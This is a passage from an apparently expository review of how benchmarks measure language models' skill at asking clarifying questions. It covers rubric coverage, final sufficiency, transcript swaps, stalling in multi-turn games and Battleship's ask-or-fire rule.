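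Low coverage with decent accuracy could mean that the models guessed well, or that the rubrics demanded too much. Some evidence supports the second explanation. One rubric, for a boy with a swollen abdomen, has six items, including his exact age, how many weeks into the pregnancy he was born, and his country of origin. A doctor could plausibly reach the diagnosis without all six. Zhao and colleagues audited 50 of the rubrics and found some cases in which the missing information wasn't strictly decisive.

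The other half of AskBench leaves the facts in place and adds false claims, which the asker must correct before answering. In one example, the user states that the diabetes drug metformin works by stimulating insulin secretion, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The rubric requires the asker to point out that metformin doesn't work that way. False claims, like ambiguous wording, are visible in the question itself. Gemini's coverage of these claims was 74.9 per cent and GPT-4.1's was 60.2 per cent, both far higher than for missing details.

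Zhao and colleagues also ran a strict version with only two turns, in which the first message could contain only a question. Gemini's accuracy on the false-claim tasks fell from 84 to 1 per cent, while its coverage hardly changed, at 73.5 per cent. Gemini broke the rule by answering immediately in 387 of 400 conversations, so accuracy in this version mostly measures whether a model follows the rule.

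### Who writes the list and who checks it

The methods differ in who decides what the asker needs, and in how they treat an asker that gets there another way.

| Score | Source of the list | Treatment of another good route | Who checks the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key questions (AR-Bench) | GPT-4o | No credit unless it answers a key question | Llama-3.1-405B |
| Closeness (AR-Bench) | The secret number | Low score for an informative guess with few correct digits | A formula |
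| Naming the missing facts (MT-InfoSeek) | A program | Compared with one chosen set | A program |
| Final sufficiency (MT-InfoSeek) | The rules of the problem | Full credit if the facts settle the answer | A program |
| Coverage and order (MT-InfoSeek, medicine) | Medical textbooks and guidelines | Marks lost for leaving the pathway | A model matches the questions, and a program scores them |
| Coverage (AskBench) | A language model | No credit for facts the asker infers | Qwen3-30B |

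Scoring by final sufficiency is the fairest method for askers that reach the needed information by an unusual route, because it credits anything that follows from the replies, including facts the asker never requested. Under AskBench's instructions, by contrast, the judging model should count an item only if the user has explicitly provided or confirmed it. An asker that works out one item from another gets no credit for the inferred item unless it checks with the user, which may use up a turn.

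Even MT-InfoSeek restricts how a model can solve its logic problems. Some of these problems have more than one minimal sufficient set, and Huang and colleagues chose one and barred the model from using the others. This makes models easier to compare, but a model may have to abandon a plan that would have worked. They report that their conclusions don't depend on which set they choose.

Final sufficiency is precise, but it works only when a program can determine every remaining possibility. MT-InfoSeek reports it for logic, mathematics and gene regulation, but not for medicine or Twenty Questions. For a realistic case, a person or model has to list what had to be found out, and can get it wrong. In the audit of AskBench's missing-detail tasks, 45 of the 50 rubrics included every critical point and 44 had clear, checkable items. Huang and colleagues compared every medical pathway with its source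 by hand, and a clinical expert reviewed ten of them.

Even with a good checklist, the scores are only useful if the judge is reliable. Zhao and colleagues had three models mark the same 50 AskBench conversations. Each pair of models agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, but agreed on the checklist scoring before the final turn in only 60 to 80 per cent. Deciding whether a vague exchange has covered "detailed dietary history" is evidently harder than comparing an answer with the correct one.

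Zhou and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-405B was 96 per cent accurate when replying to 200 questions from situation puzzles, but that figure doesn't cover its decisions about which key questions a conversation had answered. If the replies are truthful, the share of key questions answered should never fall as a conversation gets longer. Yet on situation puzzles, the score of one trained version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 14.6 per cent at round 10 to 12.7 per cent at round 15, so Llama-3.1-405B must sometimes have counted a key question as answered and later as unanswered. With errors of that size, the one-point difference between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini on the detective cases is too small to show which asked better questions.

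## Scoring the final answer and separating it from the questioning

A model can ask about every item on a checklist and still give the wrong answer, so evaluators also score the answer. Some answers are much easier to score fairly than others.

### Marking the answer

Marking is simplest when the answer is a number, a name or an option from a list, because a program can check for an exact match. AR-Bench's number game and detective cases are marked this way, as are most of MT-InfoSeek's tasks. For guessing games, researchers often call the score a win rate, which is the share of games in which the asker names the target within its turn budget. Exact matching gives no credit for partly correct answers, so a four-digit answer with one wrong digit scores the same as one with all four wrong.

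Explanations are harder to mark because the same explanation can take many forms. For AR-Bench's situation puzzles, Zhou and colleagues measure text overlap with a character-level F1 score. Precision is the share of the characters in the model's answer that also occur in the official solution. Recall is the share of the solution's characters that occur in the answer. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

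Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), who present a method for choosing questions in *BALAR*, object that this score gives full marks to a scrambled answer. For example, "the man killed his twin" and "his twin killed the man" contain the same letters, so each would score 100 per cent against the other, although they name different killers.

The score also depends heavily on length. The official solution to the puzzle about the dead man's letter is about 900 characters long. "He faked his death and wrote to his family from a remote island" is a good answer, but at 63 characters it can't score more than about 13 per cent. Some of AR-Bench's results look odd for this reason. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43 on the situation puzzles and GPT-4o-mini scored 41, even though 41 per cent of the key questions were answered in GPT-4o-mini's conversations and only 29 per cent in Llama's.

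The same problem affects AR-Bench's comparison with people. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues had undergraduates try all three tasks in a "demo-level" evaluation. The students named the murderer in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4o, and found the secret number every time, compared with 35 per cent. On the situation puzzles, they scored 67 to GPT-4o's 63, but that narrow gap may reflect the scoring more than GPT-4o's skill at solving puzzles. The trial was small and GPT-4o is long out of date, so we can't tell from these results how people compare with current models.

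Evaluators can avoid the faults of text overlap by having a judge decide whether two explanations are equivalent. *Interactive Benchmarks* counts a situation puzzle as solved only if the model's explanation matches the hidden one. Gemini-3-flash did best of the six models tested, solving 30.4 per cent of the puzzles. There were only 46 puzzles, so each one changes a model's score by more than two percentage points.

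The average number of turns can mislead if it covers only the puzzles a model solved. Suppose one model solves the two easiest puzzles in five turns each and fails the other 44. A second model solves those two just as quickly, plus 12 harder ones in 15 turns each. The first model averages 5 turns and the second 13.6, so the weaker model looks almost three times as fast. If each failure counts as the full budget of 20 turns, the averages become 19.3 and 18.0, and the better model has the lower average.

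### What final accuracy combines

Final accuracy mixes the results of two kinds of task, those in which the asker found out enough and those in which it didn't. If s is the rate of final sufficiency, then

final accuracy = s × (accuracy when the information suffices) + (1 − s) × (accuracy when it does not).

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A obtains enough information in 60 per cent of tasks, answers 90 per cent of those correctly, and guesses correctly in 30 per cent of the others. Model B obtains enough information in 40 per cent of tasks, also answers 90 per cent of those correctly, and guesses correctly in 50 per cent of the others.

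Model A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

Model B: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

Models A and B both score 66 per cent, although Model A asks better questions and Model B guesses better. On tasks where nobody could guess the answer, Model A would score 54 per cent and Model B 36 per cent.

Real models show the same pattern. On MT-InfoSeek's logic problems with three missing facts, Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 69.8 per cent correctly, and gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, answered 69.5 per cent at its medium reasoning setting. But Huang and colleagues found that Gemini had obtained enough information in only 38.0 per cent of its games, and gpt-oss-20B in 50.5 per cent.

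Comparing final accuracy with s also gives a minimum for how often each kind of failure happened. On the easier school mathematics problems with four missing numbers, gpt-oss-120B obtained enough information in 60.1 per cent of games but answered only 31.8 per cent correctly. In at least 28 per cent of all games, therefore, it had enough information and still answered wrongly. When Gemini-3-Flash had to predict which state a gene network would settle into with four starting values missing, it obtained enough information in 10.6 per cent of games but answered 35.9 per cent correctly. At least a quarter of its games therefore ended in a correct answer without enough information to establish it.

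### Supplying the missing information

One direct way to test whether poor questions cause wrong answers is to give the model all the missing facts, so that it doesn't need to ask. Huang and colleagues did this with ten models on the logic problems. When three facts were supplied, the models answered between 81 and 100 per cent of the problems correctly. GPT-5 and the Gemini models have no published figures for this test.

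These results can be used to check the formula. For games without enough information, the predictions below use 50 per cent, the score for guessing. For the other games, they use the accuracy with all facts supplied.

| Model, three facts missing | Obtained enough information | Accuracy with all facts supplied | Predicted final accuracy | Actual final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 97.6% | 63.1% | 61.8% |
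| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 85.2% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium reasoning | 50.5% | 89.8% | 70.1% | 69.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning | 90.3% | 100% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 17.3% | 80.8% | 55.3% | 28.3% |

For nine of the ten models, the prediction is within 2.5 percentage points of the actual score. These models seem to reason about as well from facts they collected themselves as from facts they were given. Most of their errors came from guessing wrong when they didn't have enough information. The exception, Qwen3-Next-80B, did far worse than random guessing, probably because it often gave neither of the two permitted answers.

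Stronger models fail less often. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, obtained enough information in 95.5 per cent of the games with three missing facts and answered 97.3 per cent correctly.

Huang and colleagues also tried supplying medical knowledge instead of the missing facts. In this open-book version of their diagnostic task, GPT-5-mini's accuracy with three findings missing rose from 55.7 to 88.4 per cent. The model obtained every finding on the pathway in about 70 per cent of conversations, up from about a third. When it did obtain them all, its recommendations were correct 98 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent.

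Poor questions and poor use of the replies can therefore have the same cause. For example, a doctor who doesn't know a disease won't ask about its signs or recognise them. The open-book result also depends heavily on the model. Even with the decision trees to read, gpt-oss-20B gave the wrong recommendation in about a quarter of its complete conversations.

### Swapping transcripts

In a transcript swap, one model asks the questions and another reads the transcript and gives the answer. If several models answer from the same transcript, differences between their scores can't come from the questions. Zhou and colleagues gave five models, all now out of date, transcripts of questioning by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. The table shows how each model scored with these transcripts and with its own questions.

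| Model giving the answer | Murderer named: own questions | From 70B's transcripts | From 405B's transcripts | Number found: own guesses | From 70B's transcripts | From 405B's transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 41% | 47% | 0% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 42% | 44% | 8% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43% | 52% | 46% | 12% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 53% | 51% | 6% | 7% | 10% |
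| GPT-4o | 54% | 46% | 52% | 35% | 8% | 13% |

In the number game, the score depended almost entirely on which model had made the guesses. GPT-4o found 35 per cent of the numbers from its own guesses but only 8 or 13 per cent from the Llama transcripts, and the weakest model reading those transcripts did nearly as well. The failures therefore seem to come from the questioning.

Alternatively, the failed transcripts may have contained enough information to identify the number, but none of the five readers could deduce it. A reader can copy the number from a transcript in which the asker guessed it, but otherwise has to work it out from 25 guesses and their replies. An average opening guess gains 2.77 bits of the 12.3 needed, so 25 reasonably varied guesses would usually leave only one possible number. A short program that listed the numbers consistent with each transcript would show which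 explanation is right.

The detective results are more mixed. Llama-3.1-8B named the murderer more often when it read the larger models' transcripts than when it did its own questioning, so its questions were part of its problem. GPT-4o-mini did worse with other models' transcripts than with its own. But models reading the same transcripts differed in score by up to 12 points, so how a model used the evidence mattered too. With only 100 cases, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the smaller differences could be chance.

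Scores on the situation puzzles varied even more between readers, from 29 to 50 on the 405B transcripts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger models handle incomplete information better. This is plausible, but the evidence depends on the character-level score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 43 after asking its own questions but only 29 when given the 405B transcripts, although those transcripts contained answers to more of the key questions. The extra material may have made its answers worse, or its answers may simply have differed in length.

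Twenty Questions gives clearer evidence that models waste information. When Huang and colleagues swapped transcripts between models, the stronger models named the target more reliably from the same dialogues. If one model can name the target from a dialogue and another can't, the second must have either missed useful evidence in the dialogue or lacked the knowledge needed to use it.

In the full games, the model that asked more informative questions also didn't always name more targets. With Qwen3-30B as the answerer, questions from Qwen3-4B and Gemini-3-Flash each removed about 17 per cent of the remaining uncertainty on average, but Gemini named 46 per cent of the 111 targets and Qwen3-4B only 21 per cent. GPT-5-mini's questions removed 22 per cent of the uncertainty, yet it named 40 per cent of the targets, fewer than Gemini.

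Huang and colleagues examined some of Qwen3-4B's failed games. In one, the replies had established that the target was something like a bear, but the model went back to candidates that didn't fit and answered wrongly. In another, it found the right group of things but couldn't tell the target from its close neighbours. The second failure is partly a failure of questioning, because a sharper question near the end might have separated them.

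### Improving only the questions

Another approach is to improve a model's questions without changing the rest of its play. Grand and colleagues did this in Battleship by having the model propose several questions and a program pick the one with the highest expected information gain. This raised the targeting score by only 0.021 to 0.026, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the model scores higher by hitting more ships and wasting fewer shots. Making better use of the replies when choosing a shot raised the score more.

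The result doesn't show that questions are unimportant in Battleship. A Captain that asks all 15 questions can gain at most about 8 bits from them at the assumed error rate, and the shots also reveal squares. The benefit of better questions is therefore limited, and it is smaller if the Captain ignores the replies when it fires.

Guess My City provides an extreme example of a model gathering information but failing to use it. Without reasoning or a list of the cities, Qwen3-8B gathered 4.95 of the 5.32 bits it needed but won only 8 per cent of its games. The pruner that narrowed the list was also Qwen3-8B, so the same model could follow the replies when it was given the candidates. Without the list, it apparently lost track of what the replies implied or failed to recall the cities that fitted them.

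Echarghaoui and colleagues found a larger benefit from better questions in medical diagnosis. They trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to ask questions, while a Qwen model gave the final answer. The Qwen model's accuracy rose by 8 to 12 per cent in relative terms, depending on the training method, so a score of 50 per cent would rise to between 54 and 56 per cent. Because they did not change the Qwen model, the improvement must have come from the questions.

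### Borrowing questions from other models

A model may ask a poor question because it generated no better one, or because it generated a better one but underrated it. *Re-Search* separates these two faults. Its tasks come from 200 papers accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The asker reads a description of the problem a paper addresses and must work out the paper's solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the method is a defence against attacks. All the papers became public after August 2025, later than the reported end of each asker's training data.

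The asker writes down its best guess at the solution at the start and after every ten questions. Because a research idea has no single correct wording, three language models rate each guess from 1 to 10 on how much of the real solution it recovers, and the score is their average. Guesses made before the first question score between about 1 and 3, which shows that the problem description reveals little of the solution.

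To check the ratings, people compared 498 pairs of guesses and chose the one closer to the real solution. Their majority choice matched the judges' in 91.2 per cent of pairs, counting ties. This supports the ranking of the guesses more than the scores. Gemma-4-31B, one of the judges, rated every asker about 1.2 points higher than the other two judges did, so a different panel could raise or lower all the scores.

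Most askers make little progress after the first 30 questions, so the experiment on borrowed questions stops there. In each round, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B each proposed a question, and one of the models chose which to ask. For comparison, GPT-OSS-120B also played by choosing among four questions of its own.

| Source of the candidate questions | Who chose | Score after 30 questions |
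|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B playing alone | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.16 |
| Four from GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.57 |
| One from each of four models | Random choice | 4.43 |
| One from each of four models | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.20 |
| One from each of four models | GPT-5.4 | 5.19 |
| GPT-5.4 playing alone | GPT-5.4 | 5.78 |

GPT-OSS-120B gained 1.04 points from choosing from the shared pool, but only 0.41 from choosing among four questions of its own. It picked its own question from the pool in 30 per cent of rounds and GPT-5.4's in 34 per cent, so it wasn't simply copying the strongest model. Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about as much from the pool. *Re-Search* concludes that weaker models can recognise a good question but often can't produce one.

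The results support the point about producing questions more strongly than the point about recognising them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 points lower with the shared pool than alone. It could have matched its usual performance by always choosing its own question, so it must often have chosen a worse one. The other three models could also have chosen GPT-5.4's question every time, but all of them finished well below its solo score. Choosing well still helps, since GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.77 points higher than a random choice from the same pool.

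A separate test checked whether the weaker models did worse because they didn't know enough about machine learning. Before playing, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B each listed 30 possible solutions to each of 100 problems. On the 24 problems where both lists included the paper's central idea, GPT-5.4 still finished 2.28 points ahead, compared with 2.54 across all 100. Differences in whether the models knew of the idea therefore explain only about a tenth of the gap.

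### Why the experiments disagree

The logic problems and *Re-Search* mainly expose poor questions, while Twenty Questions and Battleship also expose poor use of the replies. Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks. In a logic problem, the asker has to trace a chain of rules to see which fact matters, but the conclusion follows easily once it has the facts. In Twenty Questions, broad opening questions are easy to think of, but later finding one thing that fits all the replies is hard.

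*Re-Search* makes the final answer easier in a different way. A "yes" often confirms part of the solution, which the model can copy into its guess, and a partly correct guess earns partial credit. This may explain why the four models scored within 0.15 points of one another when they chose from the same pool, even though each wrote its own guesses. In Twenty Questions, by contrast, a model that has narrowed the target to two animals and names the wrong one scores nothing.

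The two skills also affect each other. In the formula for final accuracy, the gain from obtaining enough information in one more task is the model's accuracy with enough information minus its accuracy without it. This is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for Model A and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for Model B. If both models obtained enough information in an extra 10 per cent of tasks, Model A's final accuracy would rise by six percentage points and Model B's by four. A model that did no better with enough information than without it would gain nothing from better questions. An experiment that improves only the questions can therefore show almost no benefit, even when the original questions were poor, because the model can't yet use the replies to better ones.

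Testing every combination of asker and reader would help separate these effects. AR-Bench used transcripts from only two askers, both from the same model family. Where the rules allow it, one of the readers should be a program that draws every valid conclusion from a transcript, because the language models could all fail even when the transcript contains the necessary information.

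## When models ask, stall and stop

Process scores and final accuracy describe whole conversations, but a model can go wrong at several points within one, starting before it asks its first question.

### Noticing that something is missing

Huang and colleagues showed models the logic problems from MT-InfoSeek and asked how many facts were missing, with 0 to 4 and "not sure" as the options. Models nearly always recognised that something was missing, calling only 0.6 per cent of the problems complete, but they were much worse at judging how much. When two or more facts were missing, they picked the right number less than half the time.

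Models chose a number that was too low more than four times as often as one that was too high. When two facts are missing, the menu has two numbers that are too low and two that are too high, so a model with no bias would err about equally in both directions. Underestimating could make models stop early in a conversation, because a model that expects only one missing fact has no reason to keep asking once it has found that one.

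All of these problems lack at least one fact, so a model that reported a gap in every problem would recognise them as well as one that could tell incomplete problems from complete ones. Testing for that ability also requires problems that need no question.

### Asking often and asking when necessary

IN3 is a collection of complete and incomplete requests to an assistant. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to test Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained to ask more useful questions. (They are not the MT-InfoSeek team.) They report two scores. The *vague ask rate* is the share of incomplete requests for which the model asks something before it answers. *Judgment accuracy* is the share of all requests for which the model decides correctly, either asking about an incomplete request or going straight ahead with a complete one.

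A model can get a high vague ask rate simply by always asking. Suppose 80 requests out of 100 are incomplete. A model that always asks has a perfect vague ask rate, but its judgment accuracy is only 80 per cent because it asks unnecessary questions about the other 20. A second model asks about 72 of the incomplete requests and two of the complete ones. Its vague ask rate is lower, at 90 per cent, but its judgment accuracy is higher, also at 90 per cent.

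The trained model's vague ask rate was 85.6 per cent, and its judgment accuracy rose from 65.74 per cent before training to 83.95 per cent. Some of the other methods that *CLEAT* compares had similar ask rates but quite different judgment accuracy, so the ask rate alone would not have shown the differences between them.

Even together, the two figures don't show how often the model asked needlessly, because that also depends on what share of the requests were incomplete. If half were incomplete, the model would have asked questions on 18 per cent of the complete ones. If nine in ten were incomplete, that rate would be 31 per cent. Reporting needless questions separately would be clearer.

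A model can also correctly decide to ask a question but ask about the wrong thing. In IN3, the trained model recovered 67.58 per cent of the missing details, weighted by importance, so by that measure about a third were still missing when it answered.

### Where progress slows

A model's first few questions are usually the most useful. Some slowdown after that is unavoidable, so a plateau indicates a problem only if the model still lacks information it could get.

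In AR-Bench, models made less progress as the questioning went on. Zhou and colleagues ran the tests in 2025 on models that newer ones have since replaced. The process score rose by an average of 7.7 per cent between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5 per cent between rounds 20 and 25. By round 25, even GPT-4o had obtained answers to only about half of the key questions.

More rounds didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 rounds instead of 25, and its process score rose by 45.8 per cent over the first 50 and by 6.7 per cent over the next 50. In the number game, its success rate rose from 8 to 18 per cent, although a systematic player never needs more than seven guesses. The extra rounds helped little in the detective cases and situation puzzles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models make poorer use of a conversation as it gets longer. They also found that models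 asked about things the puzzle had already stated.

*Re-Search* shows a similar slowdown in models from 2025 and 2026, which had 100 questions to work out the idea behind a research paper. Judges rated their guesses from 1 to 10. The first ten questions raised the six models' scores by between 1.3 and 3.2 points, and the next 20 raised them by between 0.2 and 0.8. Over the remaining 70, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B gained almost nothing, while Gemma-4-31B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved slowly. Only GPT-5.4 kept improving steadily, which shows that there were still useful questions to ask when the other models plateaued. The researchers left out newer models because those might have seen the papers in training.

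The slowdown came even sooner in *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, where the asker has 20 questions to work out which of eight descriptions fits a hidden object. Models usually asked about the object's material first, then its shape. Jiang and colleagues found that information gain fell sharply after the fifth question and gradually approached zero, although the models kept asking.

The measure of information gain may exaggerate the collapse. The examiner lists ten typical objects for each description, at most 80 in total, and tracks how many still fit the replies. Five questions that each halved this list would leave two or three objects, and after that few questions could register any gain. But even the best model failed in more than half of its games, so already knowing the answer can't usually be why models stopped learning.

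The same thing happened in MT-InfoSeek's version of Twenty Questions, which has a larger pool of candidates. Huang and colleagues found that the remaining entropy fell quickly at first and then often levelled off. The models could rule out most of the pool with broad questions but had trouble separating the last few similar candidates.

### Two ways of getting stuck

To see what models do during a plateau, *Re-Search* turned 1,200 games into trees, one for each of the six models on each of 200 papers. GPT-6 Astra read each game and linked every question to the earlier question it followed up, or to the research problem if the question opened a new line of inquiry.

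DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B tried only five or six lines of questioning per game and stayed on them too long. One paper was about quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned that the method used statistics about the model's weights, then asked dozens of questions to guess which statistic. It never asked whether the main idea was something else. Lists of variants like this made up 23 per cent of the two models' questions.

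GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem. It opened 13.7 lines of questioning per game, compared with between 7.2 and 8.2 for the three stronger models, and often abandoned one that was working. About 30 per cent of its questions jumped to another line, whether the last reply had been yes or no, and it was more likely to follow up a no than a yes. GPT-5.4 followed up a point directly 39 per cent of the time after a yes and 24 per cent after a no, as you would expect if it was using the replies to choose its questions.

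Across all the games, scores were highest with about eight lines. The calculation allows for differences between models and between papers, so the pattern isn't just due to stronger models opening about eight. But it doesn't show that opening eight lines improves the score, because an asker that finds the right approach early has less reason to open new lines than one that keeps hearing no. The trees also depend on how GPT-6 Astra grouped the questions.

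### Whether a model can recover from a poor start

If models get stuck early, a poor start should hurt their results, but findings from two of these tests seem to conflict on this. In MT-InfoSeek's logic games, models that first requested a needed fact with their second question obtained enough information almost as often as models that did so with their first. *Re-Search*, however, concludes that the early questions largely decide how a game ends.

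*Re-Search* tested whether the opening of a game affects its final score by restarting games partway through. Each model first played three games on every paper. The researchers took the games with the best and worst final scores, cut both off after 10, 20 or 30 questions, and had the same model finish each one three more times. If the opening didn't matter, the restarted games should have ended with similar scores.

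| Asker | Restarted after | Gap between the two starts | Gap at question 100 | Papers where the better start was still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 10 questions | 1.59 | 1.16 | 63% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 questions | 2.28 | 2.30 | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 10 questions | 1.03 | 1.00 | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30 questions | 1.86 | 1.70 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 questions | 1.70 | 1.85 | 68% |
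| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 questions | 2.56 | 2.54 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 questions | 1.48 | 1.37 | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30 questions | 2.14 | 2.20 | 79% |

The gaps hardly closed, even with 70 or 90 questions left. But on about a third of the papers, the start that was better after ten questions did not stay ahead. *Re-Search* also reports that a game's score at question 10 correlated with its score at question 100, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.87. This is weaker evidence than the restarts, because some papers are easier than others and tend to produce high scores at both points.

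MT-InfoSeek looks at a single wasted question, and only in games where the next question was a good one, while the restarts compare whole openings of 10 to 30 questions. After a better opening, the model has collected more facts about the idea, so it would stay ahead even if both games progressed at the same speed from there. The restarts show that these models don't catch up after a worse opening, but not that a bad question does lasting harm.

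The scores also treat delay differently. MT-InfoSeek does not penalize a model for reaching final sufficiency a turn late. *Re-Search* scores the asker's best guess at a fixed point, so a slow start lowers the score.

Mistakes are probably also easier to correct in a logic problem. The asker chooses from a fixed list, and a useless reply removes one option and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. In *Re-Search*, a yes about a minor detail can start a long run of questions about that detail. MT-InfoSeek's results also suggest that the task matters. Huang and colleagues found fewer recoveries and a weaker version of the same pattern in its gene tasks, which have more complicated rules. Even on the logic tasks, the near-equality passed a statistical test for only eight of the 14 models when two facts were missing, and for seven when three were missing.

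The restarts also leave out GPT-5.4, the only model that kept improving steadily after question 30. A model that still finds good questions late in a game is more likely to catch up after a poor opening, so the opening may matter less for GPT-5.4 than for the four models in the table.

### Whether more turns help

A similar disagreement concerns the number of turns. Huang and colleagues varied how many turns a model had and how many questions it could ask in each. On the logic and gene tasks, models generally got enough information more often with more turns. Even with the same total number of questions, they often did better when they spread the questions over more turns.

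Spreading questions over several turns helps because each reply can guide the next question. In the pelvic-pain pathway, for example, an asker that first learns the pain is chronic can skip the questions about acute pain, but one that has to send all its questions together must include both sets or guess which one applies.

Models that took more turns tended to do better, especially when more facts were missing. On logic problems, the correlation between a model's average number of turns and its rate of final sufficiency rose from 0.19 with one fact missing to 0.66 when more were missing. In one of the gene tasks, it reached 0.97 with four missing. This is partly because a model that gets one value per turn usually needs several turns to collect several values.

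*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit. In its games, two copies of a model solve a problem together, each holding information the other can't see, such as a picture or a table of people. Each player can write up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), split evenly across its half of the game's 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. In the two-turn version, one player describes what it has and the other answers. With 16 turns, the players can question each other, but each message is limited to 16 tokens.

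Accuracy usually stayed flat or fell when the players had more turns. In principle, extra turns should never hurt, because the players could split the long message across them and ignore the turn boundaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about a pair of images fell from 61.5 per cent with two turns to 58.8 per cent with 16. Without its usual reasoning step, its accuracy rose from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent. All five models did worse with more turns in the two games where one player picks out the picture the other describes. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer versions of Gemini Flash showed similar trends.

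The fall happened mainly because the players didn't use the turns they had. In the game with photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro took fewer than four of the 16 available turns on average, even though the instructions encouraged players to continue until they were completely sure. As a result, it exchanged less information than in the two-turn version.

In an earlier study, people did a similar task with more pictures to choose from and no limit on turns or words. They took 5.5 turns per picture and were right 86 to 91 per cent of the time, even though they were trying to finish as many pictures as possible in five minutes. The comparison is rough, partly because they spoke rather than typed.

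Models did do much better at one game when they had more turns. Two players each have a table of people and must find the one person who appears in both. But the models mostly named one person after another until they found a match. Eisenstein and colleagues compared them with a simple program that proposes a random person each turn. With 16 turns, the program beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Much of the models' improvement came from having more guesses.

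MT-InfoSeek and MT-PingEval therefore conflict less than they seem to. Splitting up a list of variable names loses nothing, but splitting a description of a photograph into 16-token messages makes each message less complete. MT-InfoSeek also scores the information obtained, while MT-PingEval scores only the final answer, which can be wrong even after a good exchange. Finally, a model that stops after four turns doesn't benefit from being allowed 16.

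Models failed in a similar way on MT-InfoSeek's mathematics problems. When Huang and colleagues limited them to asking about one variable per turn, the models often asked too few questions and guessed the answer, and so did worse.

### Answering too soon and too late

In MT-InfoSeek, models that answered without enough information had generally stopped on their own. Most tasks had no stated turn limit. The researchers did cut conversations off after ten turns, but this had little effect on how often the models obtained enough information.

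Other models stop too late. In one *AFFORDANCE 20Q* game, the hidden object was a knife and the correct description was that it could pierce things. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough information to support that answer by its third question, but used all 20 questions before giving it. In another game with the same object, MiniMax-M2.5 had enough evidence by its fifth question and still answered wrongly.

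The number of questions a model asks is a poor guide to its success in this game. Jiang and colleagues report that Nemotron-9B solved only 14.9 per cent of its games, taking 8.6 turns on average in those it solved. Qwen3.5-9B took 18.6 turns on average in the games it solved, but solved only 25.1 per cent. A program that asked the same 20 common questions in every game solved 24.8 per cent, about as many as Qwen3.5-9B.

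In a logic problem, the right time to stop asking questions is easy to define, because the asker has either determined the answer or not. In most other tasks, some doubt always remains, and the asker has to decide whether another question is worth asking.

### Asking or shooting in Battleship

Battleship makes this decision explicit, since the Captain chooses on every turn between asking a question and firing at a square. Grand and colleagues wrote a rule for it. The program first finds the most informative question available and the square most likely to contain a ship. It asks the question if

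γ × (expected chance of a hit after the reply) > (chance of a hit now)

and otherwise fires. The expected chance after the reply is an average over the two possible replies, with the Captain choosing the best square in each case. The number γ (gamma) is a discount, which Grand and colleagues set at 0.95. It makes a hit on the next turn worth slightly less than a hit now, so a question has to improve the Captain's chances by more than about 5 per cent to be worth the wait. If the best square has a 60 per cent chance of a hit, for example, the question has to raise that above 63.2 per cent.

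Suppose a ship is equally likely to be on square A or square B, and the Captain can ask which. The answerer is wrong one time in ten. The Captain would hit 50 per cent of the time by firing now and 90 per cent of the time by firing after the reply. Multiplying the second figure by 0.95 gives 0.855, which is still more than 0.5, so the Captain should ask.

Now suppose that the Captain is already 90 per cent sure of A. If the reply is "A", the Captain becomes almost certain. If the reply is "B", the two squares become equally likely, and A is still as good a choice as any. The question would provide some information, but the Captain would fire at A whatever the reply, so its expected chance of a hit remains 90 per cent. The left side is again 0.855, but the right side is now 0.9, so the Captain should fire.

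Weaker players don't make this distinction. Llama-4-Scout tended to ask nearly all of its 15 questions at the start of the game. People and GPT-5 asked about eight, several early and others later. Waiting helps because shots also reveal squares, and later questions can build on that information. One human player asked, "Should I keep firing up?", which makes sense only after a hit. When Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o used the rule, they spread their questions out more, as people do.

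Asking fewer questions isn't always better. Human pairs who asked more questions tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.68, but Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o asked the most of all and played worse than GPT-5. Asking many questions can be a sign of careful play or of not knowing when to stop, depending on what the player learns from them.

The rule can also reject useful questions because it accounts for only the next reply. In the two-switch lamp problem, learning the position of one switch leaves the chance of a right answer at 50 per cent. An asker following a rule like this would compare 0.95 × 0.5 with 0.5, decide the first question wasn't worth asking, and guess.

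### When questions have a price

Battleship's discount is a mild price on asking. *CLEAT* includes the price directly in the score:

score = result of the task − total price of the questions

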